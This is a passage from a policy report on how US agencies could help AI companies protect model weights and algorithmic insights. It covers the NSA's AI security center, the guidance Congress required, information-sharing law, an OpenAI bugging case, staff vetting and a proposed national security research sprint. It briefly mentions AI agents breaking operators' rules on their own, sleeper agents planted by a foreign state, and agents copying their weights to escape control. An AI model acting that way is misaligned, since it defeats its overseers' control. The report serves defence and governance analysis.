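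Signatures can stop attacks in advance, but only attacks that someone has already seen. The NSA's main advantage over a commercial list is that its signatures may cover hacking tools no company has come across. But hackers can rewrite a tool until it no longer matches, and a state that badly wanted a frontier model would probably build a new tool, so a company could not reach SL5 with signatures alone. Screening internet traffic would also do nothing about a bribed employee or a chip tampered with before delivery, and it would be little use against distillation, because someone copying a model that way sends it ordinary questions.

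The large AI companies may therefore gain less from such a program than the smaller firms they work with, because the large companies have their own security teams and already share threat intelligence through the Frontier Model Forum. A new data-center operator or a small supplier may be more like the contractors that stood to benefit most from the pilot. Helping those firms could still protect the weights, since a hacker may go through a supplier to reach an AI company.

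Using carriers could also spare AI companies most of the slow security clearances that Thiergart objected to. If a few cleared people at a cloud provider handled the NSA's signatures, the AI company could benefit without its own engineers seeing them. The NSA would have to deliver the signatures faster than it did in 2011, because delays give hackers time to switch tools.

No published account of the Google agreement mentions a duty to fix what the NSA found, and the contractors could choose not to join the pilot. Google did make one large improvement at the time, but it did not need the NSA to suggest it. In June 2009, 37 researchers and academics had signed an open letter about Google's failure to encrypt its services by default. Google already offered encryption as an option, but users had trouble finding it. On January 13, 2010, the day after it announced the attack, Google turned encryption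 on for all Gmail users.

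## The NSA's AI security center and the guidance Congress told it to write

Under NSPM-11, at least some of the help for AI companies must go through the AI Security Center, an office the NSA set up in 2023. Six months before the memorandum, Congress had told the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by foreign states. Both jobs depend on agencies and companies telling each other what they know. A law that protects companies when they share such information was due to lapse on December 11, 2026.

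### What the center does

General Paul Nakasone announced the center on September 28, 2023, near the end of his time as NSA director, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). He wanted a single office to take over the agency's various work on AI security. The center would develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk management frameworks so that national security agencies and defense contractors could adopt AI safely, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*.

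Nakasone also said at the launch that the country must keep foreign actors from stealing its AI, according to Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center*. His successor, General Timothy Haugh, told a conference the next year that the center could help protect the intellectual property in AI, the U.S. Air Force reported.

It is less clear whether every frontier AI company counts as one of the center's customers. The mission statement on the NSA's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, covers only "U.S. National Security Systems and the Defense Industrial Base". A company that sells nothing to the military may belong to neither group. But the page also gives a wider goal of defending the nation's AI together with industry, universities and other agencies, which would include such a company.

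The AI security center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the office that works with private companies. The AI security center got its current name in 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in official communications. The order does not apply to statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so the old name can still appear in acts of Congress.

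Most of the center's visible work is general advice. In May 2025 it published guidance with other agencies on securing the data used to train and run AI systems, according to an NSA list of releases. A year later it issued advice on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other software (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments*). An AI company could use both, but neither is about protecting model weights.

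### What the guidance must contain

Congress asked for something closer to that subject in section 6601 of the annual defense policy act, which became law on December 18, 2025. In the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), the NSA's director receives an order to develop guidance that defends AI "from technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The guidance must identify:

- Weaknesses in advanced AI, especially security problems that are unique to protecting it from states. One candidate is the electromagnetic emissions of AI chips, which a spy can measure to work out secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this.
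- Parts of the supply chain or the development process that would help a foreign state if it got access to them. The state might use them to improve its own AI, or to tamper with American systems. Training code and networking equipment are plausible examples.
- Strategies for protecting AI from state hackers, detecting their attacks, responding and recovering. For a company that has had an intruder, recovery might include checking whether anyone altered a model.

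The guidance must deal with sabotage as well as theft, so it could fill a gap that RAND's study left.

The director may work with other agencies, research organizations and companies, but none of them has to take part. The director may also provide computing resources for this work. For example, the NSA could lend researchers servers on which to practice stealing a harmless model, which would spare a company the risk of testing on its own machines. Section 6601 provides no money for this.

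The director must publish the guidance, but he decides which companies and researchers should get it and whether to classify it. A classified version could describe the state attacks that RAND's experts say have never become public, but only people with security clearances could read it. Any engineer could use an unclassified version, but foreign spies could too, so the NSA would probably leave out the most revealing parts.

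### What the earlier bill would have added

Section 6601 is a reduced version of a proposal four House members made in June 2025. Their bill, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (H.R. 3919), would require the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" through the center.

| | H.R. 3919 (proposed) | Section 6601 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Theft by states and other attackers with ample resources | Theft or sabotage by states |
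| When the government should be heavily involved | The NSA must answer this | Not included |
| Contact with AI developers | Required | Optional |
| Deadlines | Progress report after 90 days, final report after 270 | None |
| Publication | Congress gets a final report with a public version | The director chooses the readers and the classification |

The most important loss is the requirement that the NSA identify any levels of security that would need "substantial involvement" by the government and analyze how that involvement would work. The analysis would have had to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment, including staff vetting, protection of the weights and measures against spies. The sponsors were not proposing to build such a place, and they specified that the requirement gave the government no new power to regulate.

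RAND had not worked out what government help a company would need to reach SL5. H.R. 3919 would have given that job to the NSA, which knows how states attack. NSPM-11 offers companies help but doesn't specify how much government involvement a given level of security requires, so the agencies and each company will have to work that out themselves.

The bill would also have required NSA staff to interview experts, hold roundtables, review the companies' security policies and visit facilities where AI is developed. They would have worked with a federally funded research center that had already studied how to protect models from nation-states, a description that fits RAND. Section 6601 does not require the NSA to visit any data centers before writing its guidance.

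The House Intelligence Committee kept the deadlines when it put the playbook into its own bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), but extended them to 180 days for a progress report and a year for the final one. If that text had become law on the same day as section 6601, the NSA would have had to give Congress a progress report by mid-June 2026 and the final report by December 18. Section 6601 sets no deadlines, so Congress has no fixed date on which to ask for results.

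H.R. 3919 itself was still only a proposal in January 2026. A Senate bill with almost the same name, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, was also still a proposal in February.

### Whether the guidance has appeared

There was no public sign of the guidance by early December 2026, almost a year after Congress ordered it. The NSA may still be writing it, or the director may have given a classified version to a few companies, which section 6601 allows.

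The closest public document to that guidance is a warning about distillation that the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued on September 8. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, the agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that had queried American models on a huge scale since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this.

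The warning listed signs a company could look for, such as a subscription used far more than one customer would need. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, it also described the "transfer stations", or gray-market resellers, that the Chinese firms used to get around limits on where they could buy access. The agencies suggested that AI companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers to make the answers less useful for training.

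This advice is about theft of AI technology, which is part of what Congress had in mind. But it would not help a company keep hackers out of a data center or notice that a supplier had tampered with its equipment.

### How a warning could reach a company

The agencies could publish the distillation warning because it concerned several companies at once and did not have to reveal any secret sources. A warning about a planned break-in at one company would need more care. Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which foreign hackers discuss a server they plan to use against an AI company. The exchange might go like this:

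1. NSA analysts write a declassified version, which leaves out how they learned of the plan. It might contain only the server's address and a date.
2. The company's security team searches its records for any contact with that address.
3. If the team finds a match, it tells the NSA which machine made the contact and when.
4. The analysts compare this with their other intelligence and warn other companies that the hackers may be targeting.

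Declassifying a warning makes it less useful, because analysts might have to leave out which model the hackers want or that an employee is helping them. The company could learn more if some of its staff had security clearances, but they would need to get them in advance, since an attack might be over before an application was approved. Declassified warnings also need to arrive quickly. In the 2011 pilot, the signatures were often out of date by the time carriers used them.

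*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for IAPS, proposed that the DNI's office build channels for sending secret warnings to industry, modeled on an existing program for critical infrastructure. It also proposed a reserve of cleared outside experts the government could call on in an AI emergency, and a faster way to clear them. Faster clearances would meet one of Thiergart's objections to the current system but would do less for staff who are not US citizens.

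AI companies and agencies have rehearsed parts of this exchange, though discussing a hypothetical attack is easier than telling the government about a real one. Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, the FBI and the NSA among the participants in a government exercise on AI security incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a later exercise in which companies tried out a draft guide to working together on such incidents.

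### What the agencies do not hear

OpenAI had a significant breach in 2023 and chose not to notify the authorities. According to IAPS, the company had judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government.

OpenAI may have been right, but it didn't have enough information to judge well. A company can see what an intruder did on its own network, but usually not who else has used the same server or tools, or whether the intruder later offered the material to a foreign service. The NSA or the FBI might have had a record of either. Even if the attacker acted alone, other AI companies could have checked whether the same method would work on them.

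Most AI companies had no legal duty to report incidents when IAPS examined the question. IAPS proposed that companies and governments share information about near misses as well as incidents. A hacker who reaches the last barrier before the weights reveals which earlier barriers failed, and other companies may rely on the same ones. IAPS also thought reporting could push companies to improve their security, because a breach that others know about damages a company's reputation. When reporting is voluntary, however, fear of that damage also gives companies a reason not to report.

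NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), presented at a government workshop in May 2026, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. It describes information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, and an incident report as a formal notice to a designated authority. A company could therefore take an active part in the exchange without disclosing its worst incident.

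In October 2026, the NSA's center and other agencies advised companies that train or test AI agents to adopt ten voluntary practices. One is to share incidents and near misses with the center and NIST, after making any reports the law requires, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

But the practices deal mainly with AI systems that break their operators' rules on their own. If an attacker tricks an agent or has planted hidden behavior in a model, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so those actions alone would not make the event a "control incident". A company that followed this part closely could therefore tell the center about an agent that misbehaved on its own but not about a sleeper agent planted by a foreign state. The practices do mention copying model weights, as something an agent might do to escape control. Theft by hackers would fall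 under the ordinary rules for cybersecurity incidents, including any reporting duties in them.

Companies may also hesitate to share information because they don't know what will happen to it. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that many frontier developers already had voluntary channels to the government. He asked for clearer guidance on what developers could share with each other under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain what they told an agency. The NSA can more easily keep such information from the public than NIST can, because NIST cannot rely on the 1959 law that defeated EPIC's lawsuit.

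### The 2015 law that protects companies when they share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to reduce this legal risk. According to MeriTalk, it lets companies share signs of cyberattacks, and measures against them, with each other and the government without being liable for doing so. Suppose an AI company finds a hacker's server in its records and sends the NSA a list of connections to it. Without the law, the company's lawyers might worry that a customer whose details were in the list would sue.

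The law is about signs of cyberattacks, so its protection may not cover some things an agency would want to know, such as a company's suspicions about an employee or what a stolen model can do.

Congress wrote the law to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025, and has since renewed it only for short periods. It lapsed briefly during that year's government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports a second lapse. The latest extension, part of a temporary funding bill, runs to December 11, 2026.

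The House voted to extend the law through 2035 in section 1706 of its defense policy bill for fiscal year 2027. That section would also require the government to keep the ability to share warnings in real time and to give technical help to outsiders who use them. A vote to begin Senate debate on that chamber's own version of the bill failed in July, and debate still had not begun by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

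Congress could extend the law for another short period. It renewed the law in September through a temporary funding bill, and on November 30, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another such bill as apparently inevitable. The report does not mention whether the new bill would also renew the law.

If the law lapsed, companies could still contact the NSA, but their lawyers would probably want to check more of what they sent, which could delay urgent warnings. Business groups have a clear interest in keeping the protection, but federal cyber officials have also warned that a lapse could discourage sharing. But renewal alone would not solve the problem, because the law was in force in 2023 when OpenAI decided not to tell the authorities about its breach.

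### Proposals to give the center a larger role

The House Intelligence Committee has approved an intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would "codify and expand" the center's role and strengthen requirements to share information about AI threats. The committee's announcement does not specify the center's new duties or whether any of the sharing requirements would apply to companies.

Committee approval is an early step, and Congress may still change the provision. The same committee approved the playbook for fiscal year 2026, but Congress then passed the much shorter section 6601 as part of the defense act. If the new provision takes the same route, it too will have to wait for the Senate to act on the defense bill.

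Rosen and Covino wrote a more specific proposal while the White House was still considering how to respond to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They recommended that the center extend the NSA's partnerships with industry to frontier AI developers, data centers and other places that hold model weights. The NSA would offer these companies help detecting and analyzing threats, and they could refuse it.

Including the data centers is sensible, because the owner of a rented building may notice an intruder before the AI company does. The service would work best if the NSA could see some of the activity on the companies' networks. AI companies may be reluctant to allow that while the same agency is seeking access to their models. They might more readily accept an arrangement like the 2011 pilot, with a cloud provider doing the screening.

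## The recording device at OpenAI and the vetting of staff

On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI software engineer on the allegation that he had planted a recorder where executives held confidential meetings. He has pleaded not guilty. Screening internet traffic cannot reveal a recorder hidden in a meeting room. Whoever planted it did not need to go near a data center, because much of what a spy would want from an AI company is in its offices or known to its employees.

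### How OpenAI found the device

OpenAI has a team that searches its offices for surveillance equipment. On September 30 the team found the recorder in an executive conference room, according to a New York Times report republished by Khaleej Times as *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind the television.

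The Justice Department described a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, a memory card and a detachable camera, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). A Chinese company makes the board. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, citing its encryption and a hidden way to transfer data. But engineers and hobbyists buy such boards for their own projects, so the hardware alone is not evidence that a foreign state was involved.

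OpenAI used its own AI models to examine the device's data and trace it to the engineer, who had joined the company in July 2025. It alerted the FBI, gradually limited his access to its systems and offices, and fired him on the day of his arrest.

Investigators allege that:

- He spent about a month, until mid-September, asking an AI assistant about meeting rooms and their calendars, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*.
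- He had no permission to enter the conference room, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). Cameras nearby recorded him close to it on nearly a dozen occasions in September, but the room itself had no camera when the device went in, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).
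- On October 5, after the sweep, he entered the room. Footage appears to show him looking behind the television, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.
- A bag left elsewhere in the building held his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder.
- His phone contained photos of another recorder and of television panels in other OpenAI rooms, as UA.News reported, relaying an article in Fortune.

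OpenAI found the recorder and identified a suspect before it went to the FBI. It needed the FBI to search his home and phone.

### Where the case stands

The engineer faces one charge of secretly intercepting conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

In October prosecutors persuaded a judge that he might flee. He is a Saudi citizen, and they said a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. He also had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12. His lawyer replied that he had an interview for US citizenship on November 6. Prosecutors thought he might have wanted the recordings for his own business, for a foreign government or for both.

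A month later the case for espionage looked weaker. Prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On November 24 the same judge released him on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

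At that hearing, a prosecutor said that one of the engineer's devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. If that is true, OpenAI may have lost a lot even without any government's involvement. The prosecutor also said that the engineer's computer contained trade-secret material, which is harder to interpret because engineers often handle company secrets for their work.

The next day prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, and a judge was due to hear the request on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that his lawyer argued he had followed every condition of his release. The trial is scheduled for January 20, 2027, but the defense plans to ask for a later date.

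### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, so better locks on its data centers would have made no difference. OpenAI used the conference room for meetings about technical research, product plans and business strategy, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. Someone listening to the research meetings could have learned algorithmic insights, the know-how behind the company's models.

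*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework for weights to this know-how, with help from 20 experts. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Some concern how to build and train a model. One example is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Other insights improve a model after its main training, for example by using people's ratings of its answers, or make it cheaper to run.

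Improvements in these methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who learns a training method can use it on every model they build afterward, while copying the weights gets them only one model. They would still need chips, data and skilled engineers, so a stolen method is most useful to a state or company that already has these.

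RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The central idea of the transformer is so compact that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Many engineers also need to know a method before a company can use it, and each may keep notes, show slides or discuss it in a café.

The study lists 44 ways to steal insights and rates many of them as feasible even for amateurs. Six are not on the list for weights, including surveillance inside an office, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, and approaching former employees. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal something by accident. RAND also warned that an internal AI assistant might give staff information they aren't allowed to see. The engineer's alleged questions about meeting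 rooms suggest that even scheduling information can help a spy.

### What the five insight levels demand

RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) build on its five levels for weights, so each also requires the measures for protecting weights at the same level.

| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private copies of AI models for internal tests; software that watches key computers for intruders | Small |
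| ISL2 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it; departing staff follow a set exit procedure | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of who may enter; screening of new hires; software that flags unusual behavior | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Soundproof rooms; checks on people leaving secure areas; strict rules on foreign travel; staff must report certain relationships | Severe |
| ISL5 | Security clearances or equivalent checks for specific insights; no remote work on them; housing on site | Severe |

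A compartment is a group of people and files that the company keeps separate from the rest, so that one disloyal employee cannot collect everything. RAND considers this separation the main principle for protecting insights, but it makes research harder because researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields.

The experts broadly agreed about the first two levels and the danger from insiders, but disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproofing. Some with a cybersecurity background doubted that these were worth the cost, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential for defending against states. The OpenAI case partly supports the second group's view, because someone hid a recorder in an executive meeting room. However, the recorder was found in a sweep, which did not require a shielded building.

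RAND thought companies might need government help at the top two levels. Secure buildings and staff checks can take years to arrange, so RAND advised companies that may need ISL5 to start planning now.

### What the agencies could add

A counterintelligence warning could be the most useful help an agency gives, because an employer sees little of what its staff do outside work. A jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets for China's benefit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors said that while still at Google, he was secretly working for two Chinese startups, one of which he had founded. He had a colleague scan his badge so he would appear to be in the office, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Google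 did not learn until after he resigned that he had presented his company at an investor conference in China. An agency that follows Chinese AI startups might have recognized him sooner.

The same case shows the weakness of checking backgrounds only at hiring. Google hired the engineer in 2019, and prosecutors dated the first thefts to 2022. An agency would have to repeat its checks to notice a new foreign employer or an unexplained payment. The man accused at OpenAI had lived in the United States for 15 years and had been a permanent resident since 2020, so the government had already had a chance to check his background.

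Agencies could also help companies search their offices for hidden recording devices. OpenAI's team found a recorder plugged into a television, but a foreign intelligence service might build one into a wall, or into a piece of furniture before it is delivered. Government specialists know more about such devices than company security teams do, and they could test a team by hiding harmless copies in an office and seeing whether it finds them.

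The help that agencies have offered publicly so far has been much less specific. In an October interview, the DNI, Jay Clayton, said that companies "need to be wary" of commercial and state espionage, as Timothy Frudd reported in The Epoch Times. A security chief can do little with that warning unless an agency also says which intelligence service is active and whom it is approaching.

### What employers and agencies may lawfully do

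Private employers have less freedom to investigate people than the government does. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company needs an applicant's written permission to buy a background report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of what the report contains. A 1988 law bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests. California generally bars employers from asking applicants for access to their personal social media accounts.

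Two other laws limit screening by national origin or citizenship. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin, so a company cannot reject an engineer for being born in China or Saudi Arabia. The Immigration and Nationality Act protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from hiring decisions based on citizenship status, but not people on temporary work visas.

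Both laws make exceptions for certain security requirements that the government imposes. An employer can reject someone who lacks a clearance that a classified job requires. A company that decided on its own to hire only people who could get a clearance would have a weaker legal defense. The vetting help in NSPM-11 is voluntary, so it probably would not count as a government requirement.

The Privacy Act of 1974 also limits what agencies can share. It generally requires them to get written consent before they give out records on a citizen or permanent resident, although it has exceptions. Applicants could consent, but those who need the job may feel unable to refuse. If an agency answered only "yes" or "no" to protect its sources, a rejected engineer would have no way to correct a mistake.

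Thiergart's objections about delay and foreign staff would also apply to clearances, since normally only US citizens can hold one and a company needs an agency to sponsor the application. Requiring clearances for everyone allowed into the conference room might have changed little in the OpenAI case, because prosecutors say the accused had no permission to be there.

### The dispute over government-assisted vetting

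Supporters of vetting can point to several cases besides Google's. In February 2026 the FBI arrested three engineers accused of stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies and sending confidential data to places including Iran, according to KTVU's *Three engineers charged with allegedly stealing Google trade secrets* (2026). A jury has also convicted a former Twitter employee of secretly acting for Saudi Arabia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty*. He had taken bribes from the country, whose officials wanted to identify critics on the platform.

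These cases are strong evidence that foreign governments and companies benefit from insiders at technology firms, but weaker evidence that vetting would have stopped the insiders, since none of the published accounts shows that a check at hiring would have found a problem. They also don't support screening by nationality. The Twitter employee who worked for Saudi Arabia was a citizen of the United States and Lebanon, according to The Seattle Times' *Federal prosecutors block the pretrial release of Seattle man accused of spying*, so a company that looked only for Saudis would have missed him.

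Opponents worry that officials will treat foreign birth as grounds for suspicion, and the early statements about the OpenAI case give them some reason to. The attorney general called it an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications". Clayton, one of the officials who would provide the vetting help, said it showed how far people would go to catch up with the United States. A month later prosecutors had no evidence of espionage to offer.

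An earlier example is the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage that the Justice Department began in 2018 and ended in 2022. It also led to cases against university scientists. The official in charge defended the department's motives but accepted that the program had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

A company could also lose researchers because of vetting. Someone with offers from several firms may not want a job that requires a government to examine their family and friends, or that requires them to get permission before visiting their parents abroad. RAND's experts mostly accepted that the strictest measures would be costly, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

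Stricter secrecy may also discourage employees from raising safety concerns. Shortly before the arrest became public, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of its rules on sensitive information. The researchers disputed OpenAI's account and worried that colleagues would become less willing to discuss safety. RAND recommends that companies protect whistleblowers at ISL2 and above, and a company that adds secrecy rules would need those protections even more.

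Both sides have a better case against particular kinds of vetting than against vetting in general. Checking every employee would be slow and intrusive, and checking only foreigners would be unfair and easy for a spy to get around. RAND proposes clearances or equivalent checks only for access to specific insights, at ISL5. A company could limit knowledge of its most valuable methods to small groups and ask for repeated checks on the people in them, whatever their nationality. It would first have to decide which methods those are and who needs to know them, which it can do without the government.

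## A proposed national research program for what companies cannot do alone

In NSPM-11, Trump offered AI companies joint research that they "cannot undertake alone", but he gave no examples. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), published by the US think tank IFP, lists projects that might qualify. Nevo was the lead author of RAND's study of model weights. He proposed that the government develop everything a data center would need to reach SL5, with the National Security Council and the White House science office coordinating the agencies over two to three years.

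Companies would not have to use the results immediately. Nevo wanted to have the tools ready in case AI became so important to national security that the country needed them. The government could then require companies to use them, reward those that did, or leave the choice to each company.

### The five areas of the sprint

Leading AI companies can have billions of lines of code, which makes their software hard to secure. Nevo wanted the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop ways to audit this code and share them with AI companies and large cloud providers. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would do the rest of the software work. It already had a program for translating software from C into Rust, a language that prevents many common security flaws, and would build on it to create tools that remove weaknesses without changing what a program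 does. It would also develop formal verification, a way of proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified, until companies without specialists could use it.

The hardware projects begin with technology the government already has. Agencies know how to protect equipment against tampering and control the signals it gives off, but they have kept some of these methods secret. Nevo wanted them to license or release more of these methods and help manufacturers pay to adapt them. Under the proposal, CISA or CAISI would run sites for testing AI hardware, and DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund new secure hardware until it was close enough to a product for companies to take over.

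Nobody has a full picture of where all the parts in an AI data center come from. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) lists asset mapping among the things the AI sector lacks because it has no official status as critical infrastructure. Nevo would have the Commerce Department's export-control office track components from the factory to the data center, including the shipping routes. The government could then list trusted suppliers, invest in American factories or store critical parts. According to Perrigo, the Harris brothers expected Chinese generators and transformers to take longer and longer to arrive as China kept more for itself. A reserve would help with such delays and after sabotage.

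CISA and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency would develop staff screening that did not slow hiring too much. Nevo accepted that this might require changes to employment law. CISA and CAISI would also advise companies on controlling access to weights and algorithmic insights. Employees who received threats would know which agency to contact, and a few with unusual power over important systems might need protection. He did not name an agency to lead that last project.

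The buildings would be the most expensive part. Nevo thought no existing site could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. He proposed three stages:

1. CAISI, the Pentagon and the Energy Department would study whether an SL5 data center was feasible and whether they could convert an existing one.
2. The Pentagon or the Energy Department would set up small pilot sites that ran finished models but did not train new ones. They could also serve as emergency shelters for a model that turned out to be dangerous or strategically important after training.
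3. One of the two departments would lead the construction of full-scale sites. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does with the national laboratories.

The third stage would take "tens of billions" in funding, the only cost estimate in the proposal. Nevo gave no separate timetable for any stage.

The last area, integrated security operations, covers services that protect everything else. Every quarter, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would test strategically important AI systems by attacking them, using break-ins, deception and software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly, which is the clearest duty Nevo proposed for them. The intelligence agencies would also set up a program to collect and share information about threats to AI systems.

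### Why companies might not do the work themselves

Companies may be unable to do some security work alone for five reasons. They lack classified knowledge about attackers, and only the government can legally take some useful actions. A security product may also have too few buyers, some of its benefits may go to rivals, or the work may extend further ahead than companies plan.

The need for classified knowledge is the best reason to involve intelligence agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers with expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art". But an agency that knows such attackers' methods could leave some of the research to companies. For example, it could tell a company how much shielding a server needs and let the company work out how to build it.

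The clearest legal advantage US intelligence agencies have over companies is that they can spy on attackers abroad. Their legal powers help less with testing defenses at home than they first appear to. Ladish (2024) argued in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that states can do things hired testers cannot, such as getting a spy a job at the company or tampering with a supplier's software. A company can allow an attack on its own systems, but it cannot give permission on a supplier's behalf. US law restricts what American agencies may do to American companies, though, so the agencies might need the supplier's permission too.

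Agencies also have exploits for software flaws that almost nobody else knows about. Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, pointed out that a new exploit can cost millions of dollars to develop and that a defender who notices an attack may get the flaw fixed. The NSA might therefore be reluctant to use its best exploits in quarterly exercises, since they might then stop working for spying.

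Some equipment for SL5 has very few potential buyers. Hardware security modules, for example, are tamper-resistant devices that protect secrets such as encryption keys, but existing ones do not work at the scale of a frontier model's weights. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), therefore listed a module of that size as a topic for joint research. DARPA (2026) similarly wrote that problems in AI for national security remain underfunded when they have no immediate commercial payoff.

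There are few buyers, but they are very rich. When IAPS examined the market, US data-center operators were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If several of them promised to buy a secure device, a manufacturer would have good reason to develop it. The small number of buyers is a bigger obstacle for specialized equipment, such as shielding against electronic spying, than for confidential computing, which companies outside AI also want.

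The fourth reason is that a company pays the full cost of security but gets only part of the benefit. Nevo's example is a foreign state that hides a back door in an AI system for use in a war. The back door would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little reason to pay to find it. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that do not. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He admitted the figure was rough, but even a much smaller share could put a company at a disadvantage.

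Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may do a good deal without help because they have money, skilled staff and a reputation to protect. They still doubt that this will be enough against capable states. Their doubt is reasonable, but it only shows that someone must pay the companies or set common rules, not that government engineers should do the research.

Long lead times were a better argument for this program in 2025 than they are now. Nevo wrote that if national security suddenly depended on protecting AI from hostile states, the country would still need years to prepare. IAPS found that security features are simpler and cheaper to include when a data center is first built, and that some can't be added later. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that builders could create an SL5 site now with proven technology. The site would run only finished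 models and would have fixed software, few outside connections and devices that let data travel only one way.

RAND's claim still needs to be tested in practice, and RAND recommended detailed designs and prototypes as the next step. The design would also not suit researchers who need to change their software every day. So the case for years of research is now weaker for data centers that run models than for those that train them.

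### Which projects need the government

The table applies the five reasons to each of Nevo's projects. The assessments are rough because he described most of the projects in only a few sentences.

| Project | Reasons to involve the state | What companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing code | Secret NSA methods | Most of it, with commercial tools |
| Rewriting insecure software | Rivals share the benefit | All of it, together or if paid |
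| Formal verification | Rivals share the benefit; long lead time | All of it, together or if paid |
| Releasing protective technology | Secrets; few buyers | Adapt it once agencies release it |
| Developing new secure hardware | Few buyers; long lead time | Most of it, if paid |
| Mapping the supply chain | Secrets; rivals share the benefit | Combine their supplier records |
| Trusted suppliers and spare parts | Secrets; rivals share the benefit; long lead time | Share a reserve of parts |
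| Screening staff | Secrets; legal powers | Checks that employment law allows |
| Controlling access to weights | None that is strong | All of it, at their own cost |
| Protecting threatened staff | Legal powers | Hire guards and report threats |
| Feasibility study | Secrets | Most of it |
| Pilot data center | Secrets; few buyers | Build it, if paid, but not fully test it |
| Full-scale SL5 data center | Secrets; rivals share the benefit; long lead time | Build and run it, if paid |
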